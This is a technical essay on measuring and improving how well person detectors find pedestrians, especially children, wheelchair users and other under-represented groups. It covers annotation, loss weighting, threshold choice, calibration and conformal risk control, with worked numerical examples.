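Suppose there are really 145 people, 45 in plain view and 100 who are hard to see. A marks all 45 in plain view and B marks 36 of them. Of the other 100, A marks 25 and B marks 24, with six in common. A has again marked 70 people, B 60, and both 42, so the formula again gives 100. But 57 people are unmarked instead of 12, and the detector that found 80 people could have a recall of only 55%.

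If the annotators record how visible each person is, the evaluator can apply the formula to each group separately. That gives the correct totals of 45 × 36 / 36 = 45 people in plain view and 25 × 24 / 6 = 100 others. The French researchers also made separate estimates where their two sources differed by sex, age or place. Separate estimates still miss people whom neither annotator had any chance of seeing.

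The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Expands Focus on Improving Data for Young Children* (2022) explains that some people whom the census misses are also more likely to be missed by its follow-up survey, a problem statisticians call correlation bias. The Bureau can check its count of young children against birth records, which are nearly complete. PRB's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census—and Why Should You Care?* reports that the survey put the net undercount of children under five in 2020 at 2.79%, about half the 5.4% estimated from birth records.

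Two lists alone cannot show whether the sources are independent, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. For a person detector, a third annotator looking at the same photograph would probably have the same blind spots, so a thermal camera or the list of participants in a staged test would add more information. Dependence can also make the estimate too high, for example if A concentrates on the road and B on the pavement, so that few of their marks coincide. Without a deliberate split like that, shared blind spots are more likely, and the estimate of 100 is better read as a minimum than as a midpoint.

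### People the filters remove

The score can omit people even when the record is complete. Li and colleagues filtered pedestrians by size and visibility, using what researchers call the "reasonable" setup. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), a set of pedestrian labels for the Cityscapes images, uses this setup in both training and testing, and keeps only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden. Roughly 56% of its pedestrians are visible enough to pass.

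The filter is useful because labels are least reliable for small, hidden people. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) used it to separate the effect of age from the effect of small bounding boxes. But the filter removes children more readily than adults. A person's height in pixels is proportional to their real height divided by their distance, so if an adult 1.75 metres tall is 50 pixels tall at 60 metres, a child 1.05 metres tall reaches 50 pixels only at 36 metres. Between those distances, the filter keeps the adult and removes the child. A wall 60 centimetres high hides 34% of the adult, whom the filter keeps, and 57% of the child, whom it removes.

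The filter leaves the child out of the score until the car gets closer. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers the 24 metres between the two distances in 1.7 seconds, time that a driver or a braking system could use. Evaluators could keep the filtered score for comparison and also report recall for the excluded people, with a warning that their labels are less certain.

### Labelling age, sex and skin tone

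To measure a recall gap, someone has to assign each person to a group, usually by guessing from a photograph. Brandão was the only person who labelled age and gender. Brandão lists this as a limitation of the study and notes that gender cannot be observed from outside. About 41 of the 589 boxes in the filtered test set (7%) showed children.

Skin tone is harder to label. For *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, the researchers first labelled a sample themselves and found that the same annotator gave the same small image different labels on different occasions. They then kept only boxes with an area of at least 10,000 pixels. With the box proportions that CityPersons uses, a person in the smallest of these boxes is about 156 pixels tall, about three times the height that the "reasonable" filter requires. Any gap in detection between skin tones measured this way therefore applies to people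 close to the camera. Three paid online workers labelled each of 4,979 people in the training images, and at least two had to agree. Only 3,513 people (71%) received a label of lighter or darker skin.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues computed posture from joint positions that annotators had already marked. If a knee bends by more than 12 degrees, for example, their software classes the person's legs as apart, which they treat as a sign of walking. The software applies such rules consistently to 194,909 people, but a badly chosen rule repeats the same mistake throughout the data.

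Researchers usually measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each label 7 of 100 people as children, but only four of these are the same people. They agree on four children and 90 adults, or 94% of the time. Two annotators who each assigned seven "child" labels at random would agree about 87% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, which is moderate on the usual scale. Despite their 94% agreement overall, the annotators disagreed about six of the ten people whom at least one of them labeled a child.

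Li and colleagues had two annotators independently label pedestrians' gender and age. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 to 0.87 for gender and 0.83 to 0.93 for age. Values above 0.8 count as almost perfect, but these come from the larger, unhidden pedestrians. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 for wheelchair type, from one pair of annotators on 102 images.

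Annotators can agree and still be wrong, since both may take a short woman for a child. Such mistakes usually make a recall gap look smaller. If annotators label five children as adults and five adults as children in the table of 100 people, and these errors are unrelated to who was detected, the measured gap at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 30 points to about 21.

### People without a label

Datasets differ widely in how they treat people who are not upright pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues put sitting people, 5% of those labelled, in a separate category and do not score them. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), annotators also labelled people sitting or lying down, and classed a wheelchair user as a rider, with the wheelchair as the vehicle. LLVIP, a night-time dataset, puts riders, passengers and people squatting on the pavement into a single "person" category, according to *What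 Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). With any of these approaches, a detector that never finds a person lying in the road could still get a good score.

Liu and colleagues say that the main driving datasets do not distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. nuScenes is a partial exception. Its data card lists 503 bounding boxes for wheelchairs, 208,240 for adults and 2,066 for children. Because one person can appear in many frames, there are fewer wheelchair users than boxes. The dataset's detection challenge also does not score the wheelchair boxes. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a set of more than 17,000 images with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but all show indoor scenes such as hospitals.

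Researchers can add a group label later with modest effort if the person already has a box, as the skin tone work did, but if annotators skipped the person, somebody has to search every image again. It therefore takes less effort to box everyone on the first pass, including people who are lying down or barely visible, and let whoever calculates the score do the filtering.

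## Training a detector to miss fewer people

Developers also use those boxes to train the detector. Training makes many small adjustments to the detector to reduce the loss, a number measuring how far its scores are from the labels. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which adds −log s for a box with score s if the box holds a person and −log(1 − s) if it holds background. A person scored 0.1 and a tree stump scored 0.9 each add 2.3 to the loss, so the two errors count equally. Developers who think a miss is worse than a false alarm can change the loss, add training images, or leave the training alone and lower the threshold afterwards.

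### The first unequal losses

Early face detectors already needed training losses that penalized a missed face more than a false alarm. Paul Viola and Michael Jones built a detector that checks small windows of an image at every position and size. As Wang, Shen and colleagues (2010) describe in *Asymmetric Totally-corrective Boosting for Real-time Object Detection*, it passes each window through a chain of classifiers and drops the window at the first rejection. A typical classifier in the chain should keep 99.5% of faces and about half of the other windows. Twenty of these in a row keep 90% of faces and about one in a million other windows. If each kept only 95% of faces, the chain would keep 36%.

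Viola and Jones trained each classifier with AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules and picks each new rule to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They multiplied the penalty for missing a face, but this affected only the first rule, and later rules treated missed faces and false alarms equally. So they applied the nth root of the multiplier at each of n rules instead. Wang, Shen and colleagues object that this doesn't guarantee an optimal result and requires developers to choose n in advance. Their method readjusts every rule whenever it adds one. To keep 99.5% of faces while passing 20% of image windows without faces, ordinary AdaBoost needed at least 43 rules, and the two versions of their method needed 32 and 22.

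*Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification Part II* (Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro, 2015) compared eleven methods on eight datasets and 19 cost ratios. The simplest approach, weighting the examples once before learning the first rule, had the second-lowest average cost, so it may have been good enough. Moving the threshold of ordinary AdaBoost ranked fifth.

### Weighted cross-entropy

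In modern detectors the equivalent is to multiply the penalty for people by a weight w:

person: −w log s    background: −log(1 − s)

Suppose that among many boxes that look alike, a share p hold people. If the detector gives them all the score s, the average penalty is −wp log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s). Setting the derivative to zero gives the score with the lowest penalty:

s = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Without a weight, the score s equals the true probability p. With p = 0.05 and w = 10, the score is 0.5/1.45, or 0.345. The weight adds log w, here 2.3, to the log-odds of every box. *Cost-sensitive Support Vector Machines* (Masnadi-Shirazi, Vasconcelos and Iranmehr, 2012) gives these cost-weighted log-odds as an optimal predictor when the two errors have different costs.

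Every box moves up by the same amount, so the boxes stay in the same order. If the model is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, a weight of 10 with a threshold of 0.5 gives exactly the same reports as no weight with a threshold of 1/11.

The weight spoils calibration, since only 5 in 100 boxes scored 0.345 are real people. Developers who set a threshold without knowing about the weight can count the harm of a miss twice. A threshold of 1/11 on these weighted scores reports every box with a true probability above about 1%, as if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers who know w can recover the probability as s / (s + w(1 − s)).

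Oversampling shows the detector the same people several times, which has nearly the same effect as a weight. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), on clinical risk models, cites simulations in which both oversampling the rare class and undersampling the common one made models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that calibration worsens steadily as oversampling increases. It also found that the standard formula for undoing undersampling fails for SMOTE, which creates new rare examples by blending existing ones.

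Weighting errors during training can do more than moving the threshold afterward when the model is too simple to learn the true probabilities. A straight-line boundary has to make errors somewhere, and the weights help determine where. This may be why weighting did better than threshold moving in the AdaBoost comparison.

### Focal, asymmetric and Tversky losses

A one-stage detector scores a huge number of boxes in each image, nearly all of them obvious background. Suppose 10,000 background boxes each have a score of 0.01 and one person has a score of 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the background adds about 100 to the loss and the person adds 2.3, so training mostly goes toward boxes the detector already scores correctly. Focal loss, introduced in 2017, multiplies each penalty by a power of the error, usually the square. With the square, the background adds 0.01 in total and the person adds 1.9.

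Focal loss gives more influence to hard boxes, whether they contain people or background, so on its own it does not penalize a miss more than a false alarm. Asymmetric losses do, because they reduce the penalty for background more than the penalty for people. The table shows how each loss affects the scores of a flexible model.

| Loss | Person scored s | Background scored s | Score of a box with a true probability of 0.05 | True probability behind a score of 0.5 |
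|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log s | −log(1 − s) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Weighted, w = 10 | −10 log s | −log(1 − s) | 0.345 | 0.09 |
| Focal | −(1 − s)² log s | −s² log(1 − s) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Focal with class weights | −0.25(1 − s)² log s | −0.75 s² log(1 − s) | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Asymmetric | −log s | −s⁴ log(1 − s) | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The developer sets the cost ratio explicitly in the weighted loss, but in the asymmetric loss the ratio is only implied by an exponent. At a threshold of 0.5, this version of the asymmetric loss treats a miss as 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The class weights in the fourth row, a common default for focal loss, have the opposite effect, so at the same threshold a miss counts only a third as much as a false alarm. A lower threshold corrects this, but developers have to notice that it is needed.

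Tversky loss comes from image segmentation, in which software labels every pixel. It uses totals instead of adding up a penalty for each box:

loss = 1 − found / (found + a × false alarms + b × missed)

During training, sums of scores replace the counts. On the earlier table of 100 people, with a and b both at 0.5, the loss is 0.16 at the higher threshold and 0.35 at the lower one. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, it is 0.160 and 0.151, so the lower threshold is slightly better. With a plain cost ratio of 9, the higher threshold would still be better, because the break-even ratio in that table is 9.5. So b/a, which is 9 here, is not a cost ratio, although it is easy to mistake for one. The formula also fails on an image with nobody in it, where the loss is 1 however many false alarms there are. Developers working with drone photographs of forest therefore need to compute the loss over a batch that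 includes some people.

### Training for a rare group

These losses treat everyone as one class, so a group that makes up 5% of the people has about 5% of the influence. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, the researchers instead averaged the penalty within each group and multiplied each average by a group weight:

loss = a₁ × (mean penalty, lighter-skinned people) + a₂ × (mean penalty, darker-skinned people) + a₃ × (mean penalty, everything else)

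The researchers kept a₁ and a₃ at 1 and raised a₂. With a₂ at 3 and a required box overlap of 0.75, average precision rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned pedestrians and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned pedestrians. At a required overlap of 0.5, both groups' scores rose by only about one point. Most of the gain therefore came from tighter boxes, which is weak evidence that the detector missed fewer people. The test included only 100 darker-skinned people, and the researchers estimated that a score for that group could be off by 17 points.

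Oversampling a rare group can help the majority more than the rare group. In *Age Should Not Matter* (2022), researchers added mirror-image copies of the children in a small pedestrian dataset. In two of three training set-ups, the miss rate fell for adults but did not change for children. In the third, it fell for both. Overall, the gap between adults and children widened. The copies gave children more weight in training but added hardly any new information, and the detector seems to have learned about people in general from the extra weight. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) lists tenfold oversampling among the strategies that failed for a model that estimates children's ages.

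Weighting training data by group can make a small group worse off. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tests a popular scheme that makes group and outcome statistically independent in the training data, using simulated records rather than images. In one condition, 13.5% of a minority had the event to be detected, against 10% of the majority. The scheme reduced the weight of the minority's true cases to about 0.79 because cases were more common in that group than average. The minority's miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. The gap in miss rates between the groups shrank, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more people in the minority. When cases were less common than average in the minority, its miss rate fell by 11 points, so the same scheme can help or harm depending on the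 base rates.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, avoids fixing the weights in advance. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise, over all settings of the detector, the largest group loss

The training software keeps a weight for each group. After each batch of images, it multiplies each weight by e raised to the product of a step size and that group's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the loss is 0.2 for adults and 0.8 for children, and the step size is 1, equal weights become 0.35 for adults and 0.65 for children after one batch.

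To train a person detector, this method requires a group label for every person in the training images. Background has no group, so without a separate background term, a detector that reports everything could satisfy the objective. When children are the worst-off group, the objective doesn't reward finding more adults, so it can produce a detector like C in the earlier comparison, which had the best worst-group recall but missed the most people. The method also gives the most weight to whoever is hardest to detect, even if they are only ten pixels tall and no weight could help.

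### Why weights fade in large networks

Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues had already noted that class weights do little in support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, when the model can separate the training classes perfectly, as large neural networks often can. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either class. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data no clear relation remained. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

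With cross-entropy loss, a network that gets every training image right can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. If m is the log-odds it gives to the right answer, the loss for a confident answer is about e^(−m). Multiplying that by 10 gives e^(−(m − 2.3)), so giving an example a weight of 10 has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from m. This is a large change when m is 2 but hardly matters when m is 50. In the long run, the boundary between the classes depends on where the training examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account.

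Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, showed that weighting loses its effect because of the loss's exponential shape, not the size of the network. They restored the effect by using losses that fall off more slowly. If the penalty is 1/m, for example, a weight of 10 has the same effect as dividing m by 10, which matters however large m becomes.

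Byrd and Lipton also restored some of the effect with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so stops m from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same from a repeat on the same image collection. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about using L2 regularisation this way, because the strength of a cost weight then depends on a setting unrelated to the cost of a miss.

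Another of their experiments matters more for rare groups. They removed many of the images of one class and cut the weight of the other class by the same factor to compensate, but the network was still biased towards the common class.

These were image and text classifiers, not person detectors. Developers usually stop training a detector long before 1,000 passes and use some regularisation, so weights probably keep part of their effect. A developer can check this on new images. A weight of 10 should raise the log-odds of a typical box by about 2.3, and a much smaller rise means the weight has lost much of its effect.

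### Cost weights in robot navigation

Ferzana (2026) measured how cost weights affect recall in a safety task, although the task was predicting robots' navigation failures, not detecting people. The study, *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, simulated 2,000 runs of a small robot among obstacles and trained models to predict failures about five seconds ahead. Straying from the path had a cost of 1, coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle had a cost of 5, and a collision had a cost of 25. Each example had a weight of 1 plus twice its cost. No collisions occurred in the main simulation, so all the severe failures were near-misses.

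| Model | Recall of severe failures, standard training | With cost weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.851 | 0.985 |
| Neural network | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| Random forest | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| XGBoost | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Logistic regression, the simplest model, gained 13 points, while the other models had almost no room to improve. But logistic regression's false alarm rate also rose, from 14% to 33% of normal moments. Ferzana tested on 30,000 of roughly 271,000 normal moments. If the rest are similar, the weights added about 33 false alarms for each extra near-miss found, so they are worth using only if missing a near-miss is at least 33 times as bad as a false alarm.

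Cost weights did improve two of the stronger models on recordings from a real robot, where the task was to predict sharp evasive turns. Random forest's score rose from 0.852 to 0.990 and XGBoost's from 0.929 to 0.989, while the neural network's stayed at 0.885. So cost weights can also help flexible models when standard training leaves them with misses.

It is unclear how much of this a lower threshold would have achieved. Ferzana tried one lower threshold on logistic regression, which gave a recall of 0.918 with a 24% false alarm rate, about midway between the two results. Ferzana compared only two weighting schemes at equal false alarm rates, and their recalls were 0.986 and 0.984. Ferzana concludes that most of the gain from the more elaborate scheme came from accepting more false alarms.

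### What needs more pixels or more images

No loss function can recover detail that the image lacks. Many detectors shrink every photograph to a fixed size first. A child who is 40 pixels tall in a photograph 1,200 pixels high is 10 pixels tall when the photograph is shrunk to 300 pixels and 20 when it is shrunk to 600. *Age Should Not Matter* trained detectors on equal numbers of adults and children at input sizes of 150, 300 and 600 pixels. The larger sizes greatly reduced misses, and the detectors did very badly on children at 150. The paper concludes that the size of the box around a person is a main cause of the gap between adults and children, and that the number of children in the training data is not. Doubling the input's width and height quadruples the number of pixels, which a car or drone has to process in real time.

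Darkness limits detectors in a similar way. *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection in Thermal Images* compared two copies of the same detector on night scenes, one trained on colour images and the other on thermal images. The miss rate, averaged over a range of false alarm rates, was 81% for the colour detector and 45% for the thermal one.

New images of a group help if they add people the detector has not already learned from, but the gains are often small. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) trained a face detector several times, leaving out one group each time and keeping the number of images the same. Recall for Black faces was 0.835 when the training images included none, compared with 0.857 when the researchers left out Asian faces and 0.865 when they left out Indian faces. Black faces had the lowest recall in every version. Leaving out women cut the gap in recall between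 women and men from 3 points to 1.4, but only because women's recall fell from 0.760 to 0.745. Men's recall barely changed.

Developers can add training images with little effort by running an existing detector on new photographs and training on the boxes it finds. *Age Should Not Matter* tested this with a large collection of pictures of places. Misses fell by up to 3.9 points for children and 0.4 for adults, even though nobody had selected pictures of children. An earlier test, *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users* (Kogure, Watabe and colleagues, 2021), instead found larger reductions for adults (up to 9.2%) than for children (up to 8.5%) or elderly people (up to 6.5%). The method cannot add anyone the first detector never finds, so it's a weak remedy for groups that the detector misses almost entirely.

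Another option is to make synthetic images. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing YOLOv11n for Reliable Child Detection in Noisy Surveillance Footage*, cut children out of daycare footage and pasted about 2,900 copies into the training images, some half hidden or at the edge of the frame. Recall rose from 0.925 to 0.937. On a test set with 3,755 children, that means finding about 45 more, and the precision figures imply about 22 more false alarms. The trade is worthwhile unless a false alarm is at least twice as harmful as a missed child. But the pasted children may not have caused the improvement, because adding noise and lighting changes without any new children raised recall to 0.935. Cutting each test image into overlapping tiles and searching each tile, a common way to find small people, did not raise recall here.

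Tran and colleagues removed all the adults from their data, so their results cannot show whether the gain would have come with worse detection of adults. Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to train a person detector to improve recall for a rare group and also report how detection changes for everyone else. *RESFL* (2025) at least uses the right measure, scoring person detectors by the difference between the highest and lowest recall among groups defined by traits such as skin tone. It trains the detectors without pooling data from different owners.

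Work on detecting people with mobility aids is still at the stage of collecting images. Liu and colleagues trained seven detectors on their car-park footage to tell nine categories apart, including someone in a wheelchair and someone pushing an empty one. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* describes a project with 5,819 images in which software detects people and aids separately and pairs those that are close together. With that design, detecting a wheelchair but no person beside it could prompt a second look.

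## Setting the alarm threshold

A detector needs a threshold before it can report anyone, whatever loss its developers used in training. The threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street photographs from 31 European cities. The table gives the percentage of people each detector missed at four thresholds.

| Detector | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
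|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| F2DNet | 3.6 | 11.4 | 20.1 | 39.5 |
| YOLOv12-S, trained further on pedestrians | 3.4 | 22.9 | 33.6 | 56.8 |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5 | 18.9 | 27.5 | 51.3 |
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 62.0 |
| ALFNet | 7.2 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 60.6 |
| CSP | 12.6 | 25.1 | 35.8 | 52.2 |
| MGAN | 15.1 | 41.9 | 44.4 | 47.0 |

At a score threshold of 0.25, ALFNet misses about 66,500 people. It draws a usable box around about 52,500 of them but scores it below the threshold. It draws no usable box around the other 14,000.

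The same threshold affects detectors differently. MGAN's miss rate rises by 27 points between thresholds of 0 and 0.25 and then barely changes, while YOLOv12-S's more than triples between 0.25 and 0.75. The ranking of detectors therefore depends on the threshold. MGAN misses the most people at 0 but the third fewest at 0.75. Further training on pedestrian photographs cut YOLOv12-S's miss rate at 0 from 5.9% to 3.4% but raised it at 0.25 from 19.8% to 22.9%. A buyer who tested only at 0.25 would think the training had failed, although it had enabled the detector to draw usable boxes around more people.

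The sweep results don't include false alarms, so they can't show how many a lower threshold would add. A threshold near zero produces many. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, ran a general detector on 21,831 driving images and kept every box that scored at least 0.001, which left about 150 boxes per image. They also calculated that one common method, choosing the threshold with the best F1 score (which balances precision and recall), amounted to accepting about 1.8 false alarms to avoid one miss. That ratio would be hard to defend for detecting pedestrians.

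### People with no candidate box

Even at a threshold of 0, the eight detectors missed between 1.2% and 15.1% of people. The detectors produced no box that overlapped these people by at least half, so no threshold can recover them.

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced misses to particular steps inside detectors. A two-stage detector may never propose a region around the person. On a 640 by 480 image, the two-stage Faster R-CNN passes only 1,000 regions to its second stage, while the one-stage RetinaNet scores 163,206 boxes and so rarely fails this way. Both kinds then adjust their boxes to fit more tightly, which can move a good box off the person. Finally, to remove duplicates, the detector keeps only the higher-scoring of two boxes that overlap heavily. If that box is badly placed, the well-placed one is lost. The same step can delete the box around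 one of two people walking close together.

The classifier can miss a person by giving them a high score for the wrong category, or by scoring every box around them as background. Lowering the threshold mainly helps in the second case, where the correct category gets a low score.

Some of the misses that remain when the threshold is set to zero may come from the detector's other settings. Taylor and colleagues' detector discards boxes that score below 0.001 and keeps at most 300 per image, and 11% to 18% of the vehicles, two-wheelers and people in their images never got a box. A developer who finds many misses at a threshold of zero should check for such limits before attributing the misses to the network.

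### Checking whether scores are probabilities

The cost-based threshold described earlier works only if the detector is calibrated. To check calibration, a developer runs the detector on images held back from training, sorts the boxes into bands by score, and compares the average score in each band with the share of boxes that are real people. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

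error = sum over bands of (share of all boxes in the band) × |average score − share real|

Here is an invented example with 10,000 boxes.

| Boxes in the band | Average score | Real people | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.002 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 600 | 0.08 | 108 | 18% |
| 400 | 0.90 | 360 | 90% |

Only the scores in the middle band are wrong. They are off by 10 points, but the band holds 6% of the boxes, so the average error is only 0.6 points. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.091. The system then discards the middle band and misses 108 people to avoid 492 false alarms, or fewer than five per person. The average error stays low because most boxes are obvious background, so the developer should check the share of real people among boxes that score near the intended threshold.

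Calibrated scores also give a rough estimate of how many people the threshold discards, which would otherwise go unrecorded. Taylor and colleagues estimate false alarms without labels by adding up 1 − p over the boxes they keep. By the same logic, adding up p over the discarded boxes estimates the people lost. In the example, the raw scores give 9,000 × 0.002 + 600 × 0.08 = 66 people, but the true number is 126. The estimate is therefore only as accurate as the calibration at low scores, and it leaves out everyone who has no box.

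The standard calibration check leaves out the people a detector misses, so a detector can be perfectly calibrated and still miss 15% of pedestrians. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) criticises checks that ignore what the detector classed as background. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, cite work by Kuzucu and others that lists ignoring misses as one of the standard check's flaws.

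Zhang and Su examine when a detection should count as a real person. They study infrared images from drones, in which the smallest people occupy boxes of about 4 by 12 pixels, so a sideways error of two pixels is enough to fail the 0.5 overlap test. Among boxes that failed this test with no other person nearby to confuse the match, 84% passed a test based on distance, and the typical error in position was 4.5 pixels. When the researchers added a training penalty meant to improve calibration, but defined correctness by overlap, calibration got worse at every level of contrast between people and background. An error of four pixels doesn't matter to a search team, but if developers calibrate by strict overlap, they train the system to give low scores to people it has found.

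### Repairing the scores

Developers can usually repair calibration after training by fitting a function that converts raw scores into probabilities. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) describes several such functions. Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of real objects in its band, so the middle band above would get 0.18. Logistic calibration, or Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b:

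new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Setting b to −2.3, for example, undoes the effect of a cost weight of 10 used in training. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which is more flexible but needs more data.

The flexibility of isotonic regression is a particular danger for people with low scores. If the lowest-scoring boxes in the repair data include no real person, isotonic regression gives them all a probability of exactly 0. The system would then discard such boxes however bad a miss is. *Beyond ECE* (2026) compared the methods on 15 datasets of tabular records and judged the confidence scores risky in 11 datasets after isotonic regression, 6 with no repair and 3 after Platt scaling. A developer who prefers isotonic regression can set a small minimum probability for its output.

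Isotonic regression never moves a lower-scoring box above a higher-scoring one, and neither does Platt scaling if its slope a is positive. Histogram binning can, when a lower score band holds a larger share of real people than the band above it. All three use only the score, so they help a developer choose the right threshold but don't make the detector better at telling people from tree stumps. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* found that removing duplicate boxes changes calibration considerably, so these methods need to come last in the pipeline.

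### Calibrated overall and wrong at night

Recalibrating the scores on all the data together makes them right on average, but they can still be wrong for day or night images separately. Suppose 1,000 boxes score 0.08 and 80 of them contain real people, so the scores are calibrated overall. If 900 of the boxes come from daytime images and include 60 people, and the other 100 come from night images and include 20, the true probability is about 7% by day and 20% at night. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should discard boxes with a probability below about 9%. It therefore discards all 1,000, which is right for the daytime boxes. At night, it misses 20 people to avoid 80 false alarms, although its operator would have accepted up to 200 false alarms to find them.

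Taylor and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that each box is real from 68 features, including the box's score, size and position and how crowded the scene is. On new images from the same collection, the calibration error was only 0.11 points. But on photographs taken in fog from another collection, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% threshold were real, so an operator who had asked for a ratio of 10 was getting about 5.

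Multicalibration, a term from computer science research on fairness, is a stricter requirement than calibration over all boxes together. The average score must match the share of boxes that are real detections within each of many groups at once, including overlapping groups such as night images and small boxes. The usual procedure finds a group and a score band where the two differ, shifts the scores there, and repeats until no large gap remains. Each group needs enough boxes in each band to measure the gap.

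Calibrating a person detector by group requires groups defined by properties of the image or the detection box, such as box size. Calibration "for children" has no clear meaning, because a false alarm contains no person and so has no age to group by. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) notes that detectors' calibration errors depend on an object's position and scale, and *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) uses both to correct confidence scores. Since children tend to have small boxes, this correction may raise some children's scores without anyone having to determine their age.

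### Conformal risk control

A developer who sets a cap on the miss rate instead of a cost ratio needs a threshold that stays within the cap on new images. In 2024, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues built software to choose it automatically. The software measures how uncertain the detector is about each box's category and position, combines the two, and finds the threshold that removes the most false detections while keeping, for example, 95% of the correct ones. It recognised 36% to 60% more failures than conventional approaches. But it picks the threshold that met the cap on the validation images, and in the earlier simulations of the Neyman-Pearson approach, thresholds chosen this way broke their cap on new data about half the time.

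Conformal risk control adds a small correction that yields a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved it for any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. For missed people it works as follows:

1. Collect n people whom the detector did not see in training. Researchers call them the calibration set, although the method does not need calibrated scores.
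2. Record the score of the box that matches each person. Anyone without a box counts as missed at every threshold.
3. Choose the highest threshold at which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the target.
4. If no threshold qualifies, use the lowest one available, so that the system reports every box.

With 199 people and a target of 5%, the rule allows up to nine misses, because nine give 10/200, which is exactly 5%. With 19 people it allows none, because zero misses already give 1/20. With 18 people, even zero misses give 1/19, or 5.3%, so no threshold qualifies.

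The added 1 stands for the next person, whom the rule counts in advance as a miss. If the next person comes from the same source as the 199 people in the calibration set, their score is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. The threshold is the tenth-lowest calibration score, so the system misses the next person only if their score is below that. They would then be among the ten lowest of the 200, and the chance of this is 10/200.

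The 5% is an average over new people and over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With any one set of 199, the chosen threshold's true miss rate exceeds 5% about 46% of the time, though usually not by much. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so many splits exceeded 10%. Someone who wants to be 95% sure that their own threshold meets the target needs the stricter rule that Tong and colleagues proposed. The table compares the two rules for a target of 5%.

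| People in the calibration set | Misses allowed, conformal risk control | Misses allowed, to be 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | No threshold qualifies | No threshold qualifies |
| 19 | 0 | No threshold qualifies |
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 99 | 4 | 1 |
| 199 | 9 | 4 |

Neither rule can recover people the detector draws no box around, and these misses count toward the allowed miss rate before any threshold is applied. In the sweep above, five of the eight detectors miss more than 5% of people even at a threshold of 0, so no threshold could get them to a 5% target. Cascade R-CNN could meet it, but only with a threshold somewhat below 0.25.

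### Guarantees for detectors, 2025 and 2026

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) applied the method to whole detectors in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. They first set the confidence threshold, then widened the boxes by a margin to cover the objects, and separately listed the categories each object could belong to. With 2,500 calibration images and a target loss of 2% for the first step, one detector kept about 19 boxes per image and had a measured loss of 1.8%.

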